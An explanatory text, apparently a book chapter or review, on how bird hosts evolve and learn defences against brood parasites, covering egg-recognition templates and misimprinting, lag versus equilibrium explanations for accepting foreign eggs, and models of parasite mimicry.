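A good early defence can make a later one hardly worth having. Suppose rejecting chicks becomes worthwhile once more than 15% of nests contain a cuckoo chick. If cuckoos parasitise 30% of nests and the host accepts every egg, it should evolve to reject chicks. But if it already rejects 70% of cuckoo eggs, only 9% of nests will have a cuckoo chick. Cuckoos would have to parasitise more than half of all nests before rejecting chicks became worthwhile. *Ejecting chick cheats* calls this the "rarer enemy effect".

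Britton, Planqué and Franks developed a broader model in 2007, in which one defence can stop another from evolving even if the second would have been beneficial on its own. Britton (2009) explains in *Evolution in a host-parasite system* that cuckoos become more common as the environment supports more hosts, but only up to the point where the hosts can barely replace themselves. With figures for reed warblers, egg rejection evolves first, and cuckoos can never become common enough for chick rejection to be worthwhile.

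Chick rejection can also evolve and block egg rejection, as it does when the model uses figures for superb fairy-wrens. Australia's long breeding season gives fairy-wrens a good chance of raising another brood after they desert, so they lose less by defending late. The predator-prey model in *A theory for investment across defences* likewise predicts that prey will often invest most in early defences, but that this can change if later ones use resources more efficiently.

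The pattern among hosts broadly fits the model. In 2009, Britton knew of no host that rejected both the eggs and the chicks of its parasite. Fairy-wrens and gerygones reject chicks but accept cuckoo eggs. However, Britton points out that hosts may not have had time to evolve both defences, and the model allows both in hosts that reproduce fast relative to their death rate and live in rich environments.

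Reed warblers are a less convincing example of the rarer enemy effect. They accept most real cuckoo eggs, so even at the high rate of parasitism on the Cambridgeshire fens in 1985, egg rejection would have reduced the share of nests with a cuckoo chick only from 22% to about 18%. Their failure to reject chicks must be mostly due to something else, such as the losses that chick rejection itself would cause.

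Hosts often combine mobbing with a later defence. Reed warblers mob cuckoos and reject eggs, while fairy-wrens mob them and reject chicks. Yellow-rumped thornbills reject neither eggs nor chicks, but *Batten down the thatches* reports that they mob cuckoos and sit in their domed nests, perhaps to block the entrance. These early defences may have made later ones unnecessary, or they may have evolved because the thornbills had no later ones.

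The cuckoo finch's hosts might show the same kind of trade-off within a single stage. Tawny-flanked prinias have more varied eggs than red-faced cisticolas but discriminate less finely between eggs, and Spottiswoode and Stevens found that rattling cisticolas rank between them on both measures. With three species, the two rankings would be exactly opposite by chance one time in six.

The measure of discrimination may also exaggerate the trade-off. It depends on how much the rejected eggs differed from the host's own, and foreign eggs tend to differ more in a species whose eggs vary more. The measure was similar in all three hosts relative to the average difference between two eggs of the same species, at 72% for prinias, 74% for red-faced cisticolas and 81% for rattling cisticolas. Spottiswoode and Stevens argue that their choice of eggs did not bias the comparison, because they gave every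 host closer matches than it would have received at random. Testing all three species with the same set of mismatches would show whether prinias really are less discriminating.

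## What happens when the receiver learns its template from mimics?

A female warbler learns what her eggs look like by seeing them in her nest, where a cuckoo may already have laid. If she learns the cuckoo's egg as one of her own, she has *misimprinted*, and she may accept similar eggs for the rest of her life.

### How hosts come to know their own eggs

Hosts might learn what their eggs look like during their first breeding attempt or inherit a preference for eggs of a certain kind. A host that only compares the eggs in its nest with each other cannot learn the wrong template, but it will throw out its own eggs if foreign ones outnumber them. Great reed warblers seem to combine comparison with a template. Moskát, Bán and Hauber (2014) report in *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* that these birds recognise poor mimics without seeing their own eggs, and also reject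 a good mimic if it is the odd one out among poor ones.

A female with an empty nest has no eggs of her own to compare with a foreign one. Yan, Wang and Liang (2025), in *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, used this to test a common cuckoo host in north-eastern China. They put an unpainted budgerigar egg, a budgerigar egg with painted black spots, or another warbler's egg in each of 104 nests. Some of the females had not started to lay, some had laid one egg, which the researchers replaced, and others had laid several.

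| Egg added | Rejected before laying | Rejected in place of the only egg | Rejected among several eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain budgerigar egg | 12 of 12 | 10 of 10 | 13 of 15 |
| Spotted budgerigar egg | 10 of 12 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 15 |
| Another warbler's egg | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The warblers must have had some kind of template, even if it was only a rough idea of what a warbler egg looks like. If they had relied on comparison, they should have rejected the most eggs when they had several of their own, but rejection was slightly lower then, though not significantly so. They also kept other warblers' eggs that appeared before they had started laying, so they weren't simply rejecting every egg that appeared before laying, as moorhens do.

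The researchers did not know the birds' ages, so the experiment cannot show whether the template was learned or inherited. But 22 of the 24 females tested with budgerigar eggs before laying rejected them. Unless two or fewer of these females were breeding for the first time, at least one must have rejected a foreign egg before ever seeing one of her own.

### Evidence that young birds learn

In *Constraints on egg discrimination and cuckoo–host co-evolution*, Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1995) studied learning in a Japanese population of what they called great reed warblers, which Moskát and colleagues class as Oriental reed warblers. Females that bred in mid-season were younger on average than early breeders, and they rejected only 12 of 37 cuckoo eggs, while early breeders rejected 27 of 32. A difference in risk cannot explain the difference in rejection, because cuckoos parasitised about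 14% of early nests and 15% of mid-season ones. Younger females laid more variable clutches, but the mid-season females that accepted a foreign egg had less variable clutches than those that rejected one.

Two experiments tested whether experience mattered. In the first, the researchers painted warbler eggs dark brown. When they replaced one egg at the end of laying, 12 of 13 mid-season females rejected the brown egg. When they replaced every egg soon after it was laid, so that the female hardly saw her own, only 10 of 17 rejected the brown eggs. Among early breeders, which were older, 18 of 19 rejected even a complete brown clutch. These females had no odd egg to pick out, so they must have remembered what their eggs should look like.

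In the second experiment, 22 of 32 mid-season females rejected a light brown egg in their first nest of the season. Other females incubated their own eggs for six days before the researchers removed the eggs. When these females nested again, 20 of 22 rejected the light brown egg. They were also slightly older by then, but an age difference cannot explain the result of the first experiment, where both groups of mid-season females were at the same stage.

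Moskát and colleagues tested whether great reed warblers of known age in Hungary would accept a foreign egg, once before laying and again when the nest held five eggs. Seven of the eight first-time breeders accepted it both times. The 11 older birds rejected more, and four of them accepted the first egg but rejected the second. None did the reverse. The samples are small, and older birds may have seen more cuckoos. Studies of several other cuckoo hosts, and one of great reed warblers further north, found no effect of age.

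### Attempts to cause misimprinting

In Japan, Lotem and colleagues returned an original egg to eight mid-season females that had accepted brown clutches. All eight kept it, and seven kept the brown eggs too. A young female that had seen only brown eggs should have learned them as her own and rejected the returned egg. Three of the four early breeders given the same test threw out all their brown eggs within 36 hours, apparently because the returned egg reminded them of what they had learned before. The young females may have learned from a brief look at their own eggs before the researchers took them. They may also have inherited a preference for eggs like their own.

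Bill Strausberger and Stephen Rothstein had more success in 2009. In *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, Xu, Servedio and colleagues (2023) cite their work as evidence that hosts accept more foreign eggs later if the first egg in their clutch looks like a parasite's. Inexperienced hosts whose whole first clutch had been swapped for model eggs went on to reject their own eggs. This shows that misimprinting can happen, but parasites rarely replace a whole clutch. A female that finds one cuckoo egg among several of her own would be expected to learn and accept both kinds.

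### Why accepting every chick can be better than learning

Reed warblers may throw out a cuckoo's egg, yet they feed a cuckoo chick that grows to six times their weight. In 1993 Arnon Lotem suggested that hosts benefit from learning to recognise their eggs but not their chicks. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* explains that this argument depends on what else is in the nest while the host is learning. A cuckoo's egg lies beside the host's own eggs, but a young common cuckoo soon has the nest to itself. A host that learned from a nest containing only a cuckoo chick would reject its own young in later years.

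As a simplified example, suppose cuckoos parasitise 20% of nests, and a host learns what chicks look like from its first brood and never revises its template. An unparasitised brood is worth 1. If the cuckoo chick is alone, the host's own young are already dead, so rejecting the cuckoo saves only the effort of feeding it, worth perhaps 0.3. If the parasite shares the nest with the host's young, suppose the brood is worth 0.5 if the host accepts the parasite and 0.8 if it rejects it. The table gives the value of a later brood.

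| First brood | Later brood | Probability | Parasite alone: accept all | Parasite alone: learn | Shared nest: accept all | Shared nest: learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unparasitised | Unparasitised | 0.64 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unparasitised | Parasitised | 0.16 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Parasitised | Unparasitised | 0.16 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Parasitised | Parasitised | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
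| Average | | | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

When the parasite is alone, learning changes the outcome only if exactly one of the two broods is parasitised. By learning, the host gains 0.3 if the parasitised brood is the second and loses 1 if it is the first. These two orders are equally likely at any rate of parasitism *p*, each with probability *p*(1 − *p*). In this example, learning is therefore worthwhile only if rejecting a lone cuckoo gains the host more than a whole unparasitised brood is worth, which is hardly plausible.

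A host that imprints on a mixed brood of its own and parasite chicks learns to accept both kinds. It later fails to reject parasites, but does no worse than a host that accepts every chick.

If hosts learn to recognise chicks only in shared nests, parasites should mimic host chicks mainly there. This is broadly what happens. *Vidua* finch chicks grow up alongside their hosts' young and mimic the colours and patterns inside the host chicks' mouths, while the common cuckoo's bright red mouth looks nothing like that of its hosts' chicks.

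Fairy-wrens and gerygones are harder to explain, since they reject cuckoo chicks that would otherwise have the nest to themselves. Lotem's argument rules out only a template learned from whichever chicks are in the host's first nest. These hosts could avoid the problem by inheriting a template or by learning one from a more reliable source.

American coots, which often lay in each other's nests, have a more reliable source for their template. Daizaburo Shizuka and Bruce Lyon showed in 2010 that parents learn to recognise their own young from the first chicks to hatch, then discriminate against later chicks that look different. When the researchers arranged for foreign chicks to hatch first, the parents discriminated against their own young, which is the mistake that Lotem's argument predicts. This mistake is probably uncommon in natural nests, because the host's own eggs usually hatch first.

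### How long should a host keep learning?

A female that stops learning too soon may later reject an unusual egg of her own. One that keeps learning is more likely to include a cuckoo's egg in her template. Lotem and colleagues began by working out how accurate a female must be before rejecting eggs is worthwhile. Let *p* be the share of nests that cuckoos parasitise, *X* the clutch size and *e* the chance that a female who tries to reject a foreign egg removes one of her own. Accepting everything leaves her with an average of (1 − p)X eggs. Trying to reject leaves her with

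p(1 − e)(X − 1) + (1 − p)(X − e)

These are equal when

e = p(X − 1) / [1 + p(X − 2)]

For a clutch of five eggs, the break-even error rate is 50% if cuckoos parasitise 20% of nests, but only 20% if they parasitise 6%. Lotem and colleagues assumed that a female's error rate depends on how much of the variation among her own eggs she has yet to see. She should therefore keep learning until her error rate falls to the break-even value, which takes longer where cuckoos are rare. While she is learning she accepts cuckoo eggs, which may be one reason some acceptance persists in host populations. The researchers could not measure how many errors young females would make if they tried to reject eggs, so they could not test whether the learning period is the best length.

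In 1999 Rodríguez-Gironés and Lotem studied the problem further with a model based on signal detection theory. Lotem describes its three stages in *Publications with abstracts*. In the first, females behave as if they already know how their eggs vary. The second adds errors of perception, and in the third, females must learn what their eggs look like by imprinting.

The model predicts that females will mistakenly eject their own eggs mainly when mimicry is of intermediate quality. When mimicry is very poor, they can easily tell the eggs apart, and when it is very good, trying to reject parasite eggs is too risky.

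Learning is most useful when a female's own eggs vary much less than the population's eggs. Suppose the average egg colour of different females has a standard deviation of 1, and parasites copy the population's range perfectly. A host with an inherited template that accepts 95% of the population's eggs will also accept 95% of parasite eggs. A host that learns her own average and accepts 95% of her own eggs will accept only 32% of parasite eggs if the standard deviation within her clutch is 0.3, but 74% if it is 1.

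In the model, a female does best to imprint on the first egg she lays, before a parasite can add one, if her eggs are very uniform or the mimicry is poor. If her eggs vary and the mimicry is good, she needs a longer learning period.

### When learning changes the threshold

Learning can also change the threshold rather than the template. Xu and colleagues gave American robins in Illinois a model egg that looked like either a robin's or a cowbird's. The next day they removed any model still there and added a deep blue egg. Robins that had first received the cowbird-like egg rejected 18 of 23 blue eggs, and the others rejected 9 of 20. This resembles the threshold shifts in great reed warblers and grey bushchats, but a one-day test cannot show how long the effect lasts.

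The researchers then modelled how such learning might affect evolution. In their model, each host lays two clutches, and a cowbird may replace one egg with its own. The host compares the largest egg with the second largest and throws out the largest if the difference exceeds its threshold. "Size" can stand for any feature of the egg. A host that throws out an egg in its first clutch has a stricter threshold in its second. Host eggs, cowbird eggs and the hosts' initial threshold all evolve.

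As the effect of learning increased from a low level, hosts evolved stricter initial thresholds. Cowbird eggs also became more like host eggs, but only when cowbirds parasitised about 20% of nests. When they parasitised 60% or more, or when learning was very strong, cowbird eggs evolved to be smaller than host eggs, which made the mimicry worse. This happened because the model's hosts throw out only unusually large eggs. Xu and colleagues expect that real hosts would start rejecting unusually small eggs too. Very strong learning also made hosts throw out more of their own eggs, so the initial threshold began to loosen again.

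The hosts in this model compare eggs within the clutch and never learn a template, so they cannot misimprint. The model supports a link between experience of rejection and closer mimicry under some conditions, but it does not show how hosts learning to recognize their own eggs would affect the arms race.

### Protecting the template

Learning only while no mimics are present would avoid misimprinting, but that period may be too short for the receiver to learn how much its own cues vary. The table illustrates this trade-off for the Japanese warblers. Cuckoos parasitised about 15% of their nests, and Lotem and colleagues knew the day of laying for 53 cuckoo eggs. The table assumes that cuckoos lay in the afternoon and warblers in the morning. It also assumes that a female's template is the average of the eggs she has seen, and that her threshold would reject 5% of her own eggs if she knew their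 true average.

| Own eggs the female has learned from | Chance that a cuckoo has already laid | Own eggs she would later reject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 17% |
| 3 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 13% | 7% |

A longer learning period gives a host female a better estimate of what her own eggs look like, but exposes her to more cuckoo eggs. Using the first egg as her template works well if she lays uniform eggs, but is less safe in Hungary, where cuckoos often lay just before the warblers start.

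An inherited limit on how far the template can widen would keep out crude mimics at any time. Such a limit might explain why the Japanese females did not start rejecting their own eggs. It might also explain why great reed warblers in an earlier Hungarian experiment did not learn to accept their eggs when researchers added spots to them soon after laying. But a limit that suits the average female would cause one with unusually variable eggs to reject more of her own. If the limit lies two standard deviations from the average for a typical female, a female whose eggs vary twice as much will reject 32% of her own. The limit also does little against good mimics, whose eggs fall within it.

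A template that never changes can become outdated. *Sex roles in egg recognition and egg polymorphism in avian brood parasitism* (2012) gives the example of parrotbills, songbirds that common cuckoos parasitise. A male that learns one egg colour with his first mate may reject his own offspring if his next mate lays eggs of another colour. Great reed warblers' eggs also vary between breeding attempts, so these birds may need to update their template regularly.

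But continued updating introduces new errors. Suppose one in ten of the eggs a female accepts is a mimic that differs from her own average egg by three standard deviations. If her template follows the average of the eggs she accepts, it will settle 0.3 standard deviations towards the mimics, making her more likely to accept the next one. Giving each new egg less weight slows this drift but does not prevent it. She could update only from the first egg of each clutch, but a warbler that breeds for just one or two summers would then see very little of the variation among her own eggs.

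## Why do many hosts accept foreign eggs?

Misimprinting can hardly explain why a whole species accepts cuckoo eggs, though it might explain why some young females do. The dunnock, a small brown songbird, lays plain turquoise eggs but shows no sign of rejecting the pale brown, densely spotted eggs of the cuckoos that specialise on it. According to *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, cuckoos in Britain parasitise dunnocks about as often as they parasitise hosts that throw out foreign eggs.

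Biologists have proposed two explanations. Under *evolutionary lag*, the host would do better to reject foreign eggs, but rejection has not yet evolved or is still spreading. Under *equilibrium*, acceptance is the host's best available response, so it would persist however long host and parasite lived together.

Many hosts besides the dunnock accept foreign eggs. Davies compiled experiments from four continents in which researchers put eggs unlike the host's own into nests, and sorted the host species by how often they rejected those eggs.

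| Share of foreign eggs rejected | Cowbird hosts (51 species) | Cuckoo hosts (58 species) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% ("acceptors") | 27 (53%) | 15 (26%) |
| 26–75% | 5 (10%) | 17 (29%) |
| Over 75% | 19 (37%) | 26 (45%) |

The model eggs differed between hosts, and a species average can hide large differences between populations. Even so, cowbird hosts are clearly more likely to be acceptors and less likely to have intermediate rejection rates.

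### The case for lag

If acceptance were the best response, species that accept foreign eggs should lose less to parasites than species that reject them, or find rejection harder. Rothstein (1975), in *An Experimental and Teleonomic Investigation of Avian Brood Parasitism*, looked for such differences by placing cowbird eggs, mostly artificial, in 640 nests of 43 North American species. Of the species he tested more than a few times, some rejected at least 88% of the eggs and the rest rejected at most 42%. He found no relation between how often a species rejected eggs and how much a cowbird would harm it. Eastern phoebes kept 47 of 50 cowbird eggs, although a pair has almost no chance of raising any of its own young if a cowbird hatches in its nest.

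In another paper from the same year, Rothstein calculated how fast rejection should spread among phoebes if cowbirds parasitised 19% of their nests. Rejecters would increase from 5% to 95% of the population in about a hundred generations. A host that still accepts every egg may therefore lack the mutation for rejection, or may not have been parasitised long enough for rejection to spread.

Many cowbird hosts have had little time to adapt. Cowbirds feed in open country, and they spread through eastern North America only in the last few centuries, as settlers cleared the forests. Hosoi and Rothstein (2000), in *Nest desertion and cowbird parasitism*, compared 60 host populations from 35 species. Species of open habitats, which have lived with cowbirds longest, deserted parasitised nests more often than forest species did. Among the open-country species, those that lose most to cowbirds deserted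 most often, while forest species showed no such pattern. We would expect this if only the long-standing hosts had had time to adapt.

However, Hosoi and Rothstein measured desertion and concluded that few or no hosts desert because of the cowbird's egg. Those that do desert may be reacting to the adult cowbird. The evidence on egg rejection is weaker. Rothstein found in his 1975 experiments that all the rejecters and 20 of the 23 main acceptors bred at least partly on the Great Plains, the cowbird's original home. Two acceptors, the eastern meadowlark and the vesper sparrow, even nest on treeless grassland, where they should have had the longest exposure to cowbirds.

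### How rejection can stop itself from spreading

Rejecting foreign eggs makes parasites scarcer, which reduces the advantage of rejecting. In 1993 Fugo Takasu and colleagues built this feedback into a model of one specialist parasite and one host, in which each host bird inherits either acceptance or rejection. Takasu (1999) explains the model in *The role of theoretical models explaining the relationships between brood parasites*. A parasitised pair of accepters raises no young. Rejecters escape most of that loss but sometimes throw out their own eggs, so they do better than accepters only if parasite density exceeds a threshold.

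If every host accepts, parasites usually multiply past the threshold and rejecters begin to spread. Parasites can breed only in accepters' nests, so their numbers fall as rejecters spread. Once parasites are back at the threshold, accepters and rejecters do equally well and the mix stays stable. If rejecters became any more common, parasites would drop below the threshold and accepters would increase again.

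The final share of hosts that reject foreign eggs depends on how abundant the host is. As a simplified example, suppose a female parasite would leave four breeding daughters if every host accepted her eggs. The parasite population is stable when each female leaves one, so three-quarters of hosts must reject them. If hosts were twice as common and she found twice as many nests, seven-eighths would have to reject. The share never reaches 100%, because the parasite would die out first. If hosts are so scarce that parasites never become common enough to favor rejection, it does not spread.

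*Why Do All Host Species Not Show Defense Against Avian Brood Parasitism* (Takasu, 1998) extends the model to a generalist parasite such as the cowbird, with a separate threshold for each host species. The hosts with the lowest thresholds evolve rejection first, which reduces the number of parasites the others face. Parasite density settles at the threshold of one species, which ends up with both accepters and rejecters, while species with lower thresholds all reject and those with higher thresholds all accept.

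This would explain why so few cowbird hosts fall in the middle of Davies's table. Cuckoo hosts would be more spread out because each has its own specialist lineage of cuckoos and reaches its own balance. But lag can also explain these figures, because cowbirds tend to parasitise a larger share of nests than cuckoos do, so rejection should spread quickly through a cowbird host population once it appears. Many species became cowbird hosts so recently that rejection may not have appeared in them yet.

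Takasu suggested checking whether the hosts with the lowest thresholds are the ones that reject. The equilibrium hypothesis predicts that they are, while the lag hypothesis predicts no pattern, because a mutation for rejection is no more likely to arise where it would be most useful. The cowbird hosts that reject do tend to be larger birds, which may damage fewer of their own eggs when removing a foreign one. But among European cuckoo hosts, Davies reports that rejection of odd eggs is unrelated to how often cuckoos parasitise the species or how well it can remove an egg.

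The model's two inherited types are also a simplification. Of the Japanese warblers that Lotem and colleagues studied, 94% could reject an egg very unlike their own, but the population rejected only 61.5% of cuckoo eggs, so most of the birds that kept a cuckoo egg were capable of rejection. Takasu expects a similar balance if birds adjust their behaviour instead of inheriting it.

### How much does a host lose by rejecting?

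Accepting foreign eggs can be an evolutionary equilibrium only if rejecting them can also harm the host. For reed warblers, the harm is great enough that rejecting a good mimic is worthwhile only if cuckoos parasitise at least about 19% of nests. To see whether this is typical, Stokke, Røskaft and colleagues (2016), in *Disappearance of eggs from non-parasitized nests of brood parasite hosts*, counted how often single eggs vanished from unparasitised nests in eight populations of seven European species.

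Suppose a rejecter with a clutch of *F* eggs mistakenly throws out an average of *δ* of them per nest. If the parasite's chick would destroy the whole brood, rejection breaks even when the share of parasitised nests is

p = δ/(F − 1)

With five eggs and one mistake in every hundred nests, *p* is only 0.25%. If half the pairs are accepters, who make no such mistakes, the rejecters must cause all the losses, so both *δ* and *p* double.

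Eggs vanished from 7–7.4% of nests in reed and great reed warblers, but from less than 1% in the other five species. Stokke and colleagues counted every loss as a host mistakenly rejecting its own egg, which overstates the harm rejection does. Even so, the break-even rate, the level of parasitism at which rejecting and accepting do equally well, was mostly between zero and 1.2%. It could reach 7.7% in great reed warblers and 23.3% in reed warblers, depending on how many birds were rejecters. Actual parasitism was below the break-even rate only in Spanish reed warblers, where it was 2%.

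Mistakes may therefore limit egg rejection in reed warblers, but probably not in most hosts. They are especially unlikely to explain why dunnocks accept foreign eggs, because a dunnock would have to confuse a plain turquoise egg with a spotted brown one.

Some hosts may be physically unable to eject the egg. Cowbird eggs have thick shells, and a bird with a small bill may have to choose between deserting the nest and accepting the egg. Accepting can be better if nest sites are scarce, if food runs short later in the season, or if some of the host's own young survive alongside the cowbird. Rothstein tested whether hosts accept eggs because they can't eject them. He gave miniature cowbird eggs to four species that accept normal ones, and they kept 52 of 60.

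That result is less decisive than it looks, because a species that could never remove a normal cowbird egg would have gained little by evolving to recognise one, and so might keep a small egg too. But this argument doesn't work for phoebes, because one of Rothstein's phoebes removed an egg much larger than a cowbird's.

In Australia, long breeding seasons may make acceptance less harmful. A pair of splendid fairy-wrens that raises a cuckoo can often produce as many young by the end of the season as an unparasitised pair, though Davies points out that the wrens would still save effort by rejecting the egg. *The evolution of egg rejection by cuckoo hosts in Australia and Europe* (2005) tested the idea across species and found that the best predictor of rejection was whether cuckoos used the species as a host, ahead of features such as clutch size or the time available to nest again.

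### Parasites that retaliate

Some hosts may accept a foreign egg because the parasite would destroy their brood if they threw it out. Amotz Zahavi proposed this "Mafia" hypothesis in 1979. In 1995 Manuel Soler and colleagues reported experimental evidence for it in magpies parasitised by great spotted cuckoos.

Suppose a host that rejects and escapes retaliation raises a brood worth 1. If it accepts, its own surviving young are worth *a*. If the parasite retaliates, with probability *v*, the host can only nest again, which is worth *b*. Accepting is better if *a* is greater than (1 − v) + vb, or

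v > (1 − a)/(1 − b)

Let a host's breeding success be 1 if it rejects the foreign egg and escapes retaliation, *b* if it rejects the egg and the parasite retaliates, and *a* if it accepts the egg. Retaliation favours acceptance only if *a* is greater than *b* and the parasite retaliates often enough. If *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.2, the parasite must retaliate against more than 75% of rejections. Magpies can meet the first condition because some of their chicks survive alongside the great spotted cuckoo's. For hosts of the common cuckoo, such as the dunnock, *a* is zero, so retaliation cannot explain acceptance, however likely it is.

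### Recognising an egg and keeping it

A host that keeps a foreign egg may have noticed it, like the reed warblers that pecked at Lindholm's resin eggs. Soler, Ruiz-Raya and colleagues (2017), in *Relationships between egg-recognition and egg-ejection in a grasp-ejector species*, separate rejection into recognising the egg, deciding what to do and removing it. They filmed blackbirds at 85 nests with an added egg and counted the egg as recognised if the female touched it more often than females touched eggs in 95% of the nests without an added egg. By this measure, the blackbirds recognised but kept 20% of the added eggs.

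Some of these birds may have been unable to remove the egg, since a third type used in the experiment was a quail egg, which was very hard to grip. In the experiment with weighted eggs, which blackbirds could grip, Ruiz-Raya and colleagues found that the birds ejected only 21% of the heavy ones. No blackbird was filmed dropping a heavy egg while trying to lift it, so they may have lacked motivation more than strength. Rufous-tailed scrub robins, regular cuckoo hosts in southern Spain, kept 80% of the eggs they had pecked, even when these were real sparrow eggs that they could easily have pierced.

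Whether a host ejects an egg it recognises as foreign can depend on the risk of parasitism. Daurian redstarts in north-eastern China mostly lay their first clutches before the cuckoos arrive. Earlier work there found that they ejected every foreign egg they recognised when cuckoos were a threat, but kept half of them when there was no threat. *Egg‐Inspection Frequency Predicts Egg Recognition but Not Ejection in a Cuckoo Host* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment done entirely at the riskier time of year. Females that inspected the clutch more often were more likely to peck the model egg but no more likely to eject it, and six females pecked the egg but kept it. The paper's counts of females that recognised the egg are inconsistent, so they give no reliable rate.

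The simplest version of the lag hypothesis, that the host has not yet evolved the ability to recognise a foreign egg, cannot explain why these birds accept one. An equilibrium, or an acceptance threshold that shifts with the risk of parasitism, explains their behaviour better. Filming dunnock nests in the same way would help show whether dunnocks overlook the cuckoo's egg or notice it and leave it in the nest.

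### A tug-of-war over recognition

Sheehan and Reeve describe another kind of equilibrium, in which recognition remains poor because the mimic has more to gain from a mistake than the genuine partner has to lose. In their model, each party can invest in the outcome. The genuine partner can become more distinctive, the receiver can sharpen its senses or learn for longer, and the mimic can improve its disguise. If *x* is the combined effort of receiver and partner and *y* is the mimic's effort, the chance that the receiver chooses the partner over the mimic is

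A = x/(x + y)

leaving out a small constant. Each party's *stake* is the difference that the receiver's choice makes to its fitness. Let the stakes be *R* for the receiver, *G* for the genuine partner and *K* for the mimic. A unit of effort reduces the fitness of the partner or the mimic by one unit, while the receiver loses the square of its effort.

Each party invests until a little more effort would lose as much as it gains. For the partner this means Gy/(x + y)² = 1, and for the mimic Kx/(x + y)² = 1. It follows that Gy = Kx, so

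A = G/(G + K)

The receiver's stake no longer appears. The partner benefits from the total effort *x*, whoever supplies it, so if the receiver invests more, the partner invests exactly that much less.

Solving the same two equations gives *x* = G²K/(G + K)² and *y* = GK²/(G + K)². The receiver supplies R/(2G) of *x* and the partner supplies the rest. The paper's simplified formula for the mimic's effort appears to contain a misprint, with the mimic's stake in place of the partner's. The misprint would halve *y* in the following example, where *G* is 6 and *K* is 3.

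| Receiver's stake, R | Receiver's effort | Partner's effort | Mimic's effort | Accuracy, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 16 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 32 | 1.72 | 0 | 0.55 | 76% |

At a stake of 16, the receiver supplies all the effort that the partner would want. Above that stake, which is 2G³K/(G + K)² in general, accuracy rises with the receiver's stake because the partner has no effort left to withdraw. Below it, the partner's withdrawal exactly cancels the receiver's added effort, but this also depends on the partner losing the same amount for every unit of effort. If the partner's losses grew with the square of its effort, as the receiver's do, the receiver's stake would affect accuracy at every level.

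Sheehan and Reeve then multiply each party's stake by how often it is in such a contest. They use this to explain why honeybee workers don't seem to favour their full sisters among the larvae they feed. If a queen has mated equally with 20 males, only 5% of the workers a larva meets are its full sisters. Nearly every larva therefore gains more by hiding its paternity than by advertising it.

They apply the same reasoning to brood parasites. Every parasite chick starts life among host young, but most host young never meet a parasite. If the stakes are equal and one nest in ten is parasitised, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or 9%. That would be worse than choosing at random, so the figure is better read as a sign of which side has the advantage than as an actual accuracy.

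The model fits eggs less well than chicks. The female that judges the eggs also laid them, so receiver and partner are not really separate, and the model leaves out relatedness. It also does little to explain why dunnocks accept cuckoo eggs, since those eggs look nothing like the dunnock's own and so show no investment in visual mimicry.

### What happens when parasitism begins, rises or ends

Both explanations allow a new host to accept foreign eggs at first, but they differ on how long this should last and whether rejection should then spread through the whole population or stop at an equilibrium before that. Clare Kelly's model predicts that rejection could evolve in 97 years if half of all nests are parasitised, but would take 1,974 years if 2% are. In Takasu's 1993 model, rejection spreads within several hundred years, so Takasu argues that most cuckoo hosts should be close to equilibrium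 by now. Davies and Brooke had calculated several thousand years, but they assumed a constant rate of parasitism, whereas parasites in Takasu's model multiply while the host is undefended.

The red wattlebird in Australia is one of the few hosts whose parasitism began recently enough for its start to be dated. *An Experimental Test of Defenses Against Avian Brood Parasitism* (2021) examined whether wattlebirds eject model eggs. The Pacific koel, a cuckoo whose chick kills the host's young, had used wattlebirds in Sydney for between 38 and 86 years and parasitised 24% of their nests. The wattlebirds ejected few or none of the model eggs, including plain blue ones. The magpie-lark and the noisy friarbird, which the koel has parasitised for longer, ejected many.

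The wattlebird's acceptance of koel eggs looks like evolutionary lag. Acceptance might be an equilibrium if koel eggs were too similar to the wattlebird's own to reject safely, but friarbird eggs resemble koel eggs just as closely. Wattlebirds in Sydney did attack a stuffed koel more than a stuffed nest predator, probably because birds can learn this defence from one another without genetic change. Still, 86 years is too short to show whether egg rejection will spread, or how far.

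If hosts accept foreign eggs because rejection has not had time to evolve (the lag hypothesis), rejection should keep spreading when parasitism rises. If they accept because rejecting would do them more harm than good (the equilibrium hypothesis), it should level off. In Spain, rejection by magpies increased by 28% in nine years as the share of nests parasitised by great spotted cuckoos rose from 40% to 60%. However, individual birds may have become stricter, as reed warblers do when cuckoos are common, rather than the population having evolved, and nine years is too short to show whether rejection will level off.

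If the risk of rejecting their own eggs by mistake is what keeps hosts accepting foreign ones, hosts should shift back towards acceptance when parasitism ends, because they would still make mistakes but no longer benefit from rejecting. But village weavers on Hispaniola kept their ability to recognise foreign eggs for about a hundred generations without a mimic. Magpie-larks and friarbirds also rejected model eggs at sites where researchers had found no koel eggs in their nests. Rejection evidently does these species little harm, which makes it harder to argue that similar hosts accept foreign eggs because rejecting them would be worse.

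Rare parasitism might also maintain egg rejection without being noticed. Stokke and colleagues mention 325 records of cuckoo eggs in chaffinch nests among 58,000 cases of parasitism across Europe, but eggs that chaffinches throw out at once go unrecorded. They estimate that the break-even rate for chaffinches, the parasitism rate above which rejection benefits the host, is zero, so even these occasional eggs could be enough to maintain rejection.

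Davies proposed a way to test the lag hypothesis without waiting centuries to see whether hosts evolve rejection. If lag explains acceptance, the cuckoo lineages that began using their hosts most recently should have the least discriminating hosts and the poorest mimicry. Biologists have since begun to date the maternal lineages of cuckoos, so they could now compare the age of the lineage that parasitizes dunnocks with the ages of lineages whose hosts reject foreign eggs.

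## Why do imperfect mimics persist?

Cuckoos that lay in dunnock nests do not need mimicry, because dunnocks accept their eggs anyway. Predators are choosier, but poor mimics survive among them too. Many hoverflies have a wasp's yellow and black colours but a fly's body, wings and short antennae, and people can easily tell them from wasps. Chittka and Osorio (2007), in *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry*, describe experiments from 1935 in which Mostler offered such insects to laboratory-reared birds. The birds attacked everything at first, but after encountering a wasp they also avoided fairly crude mimics.

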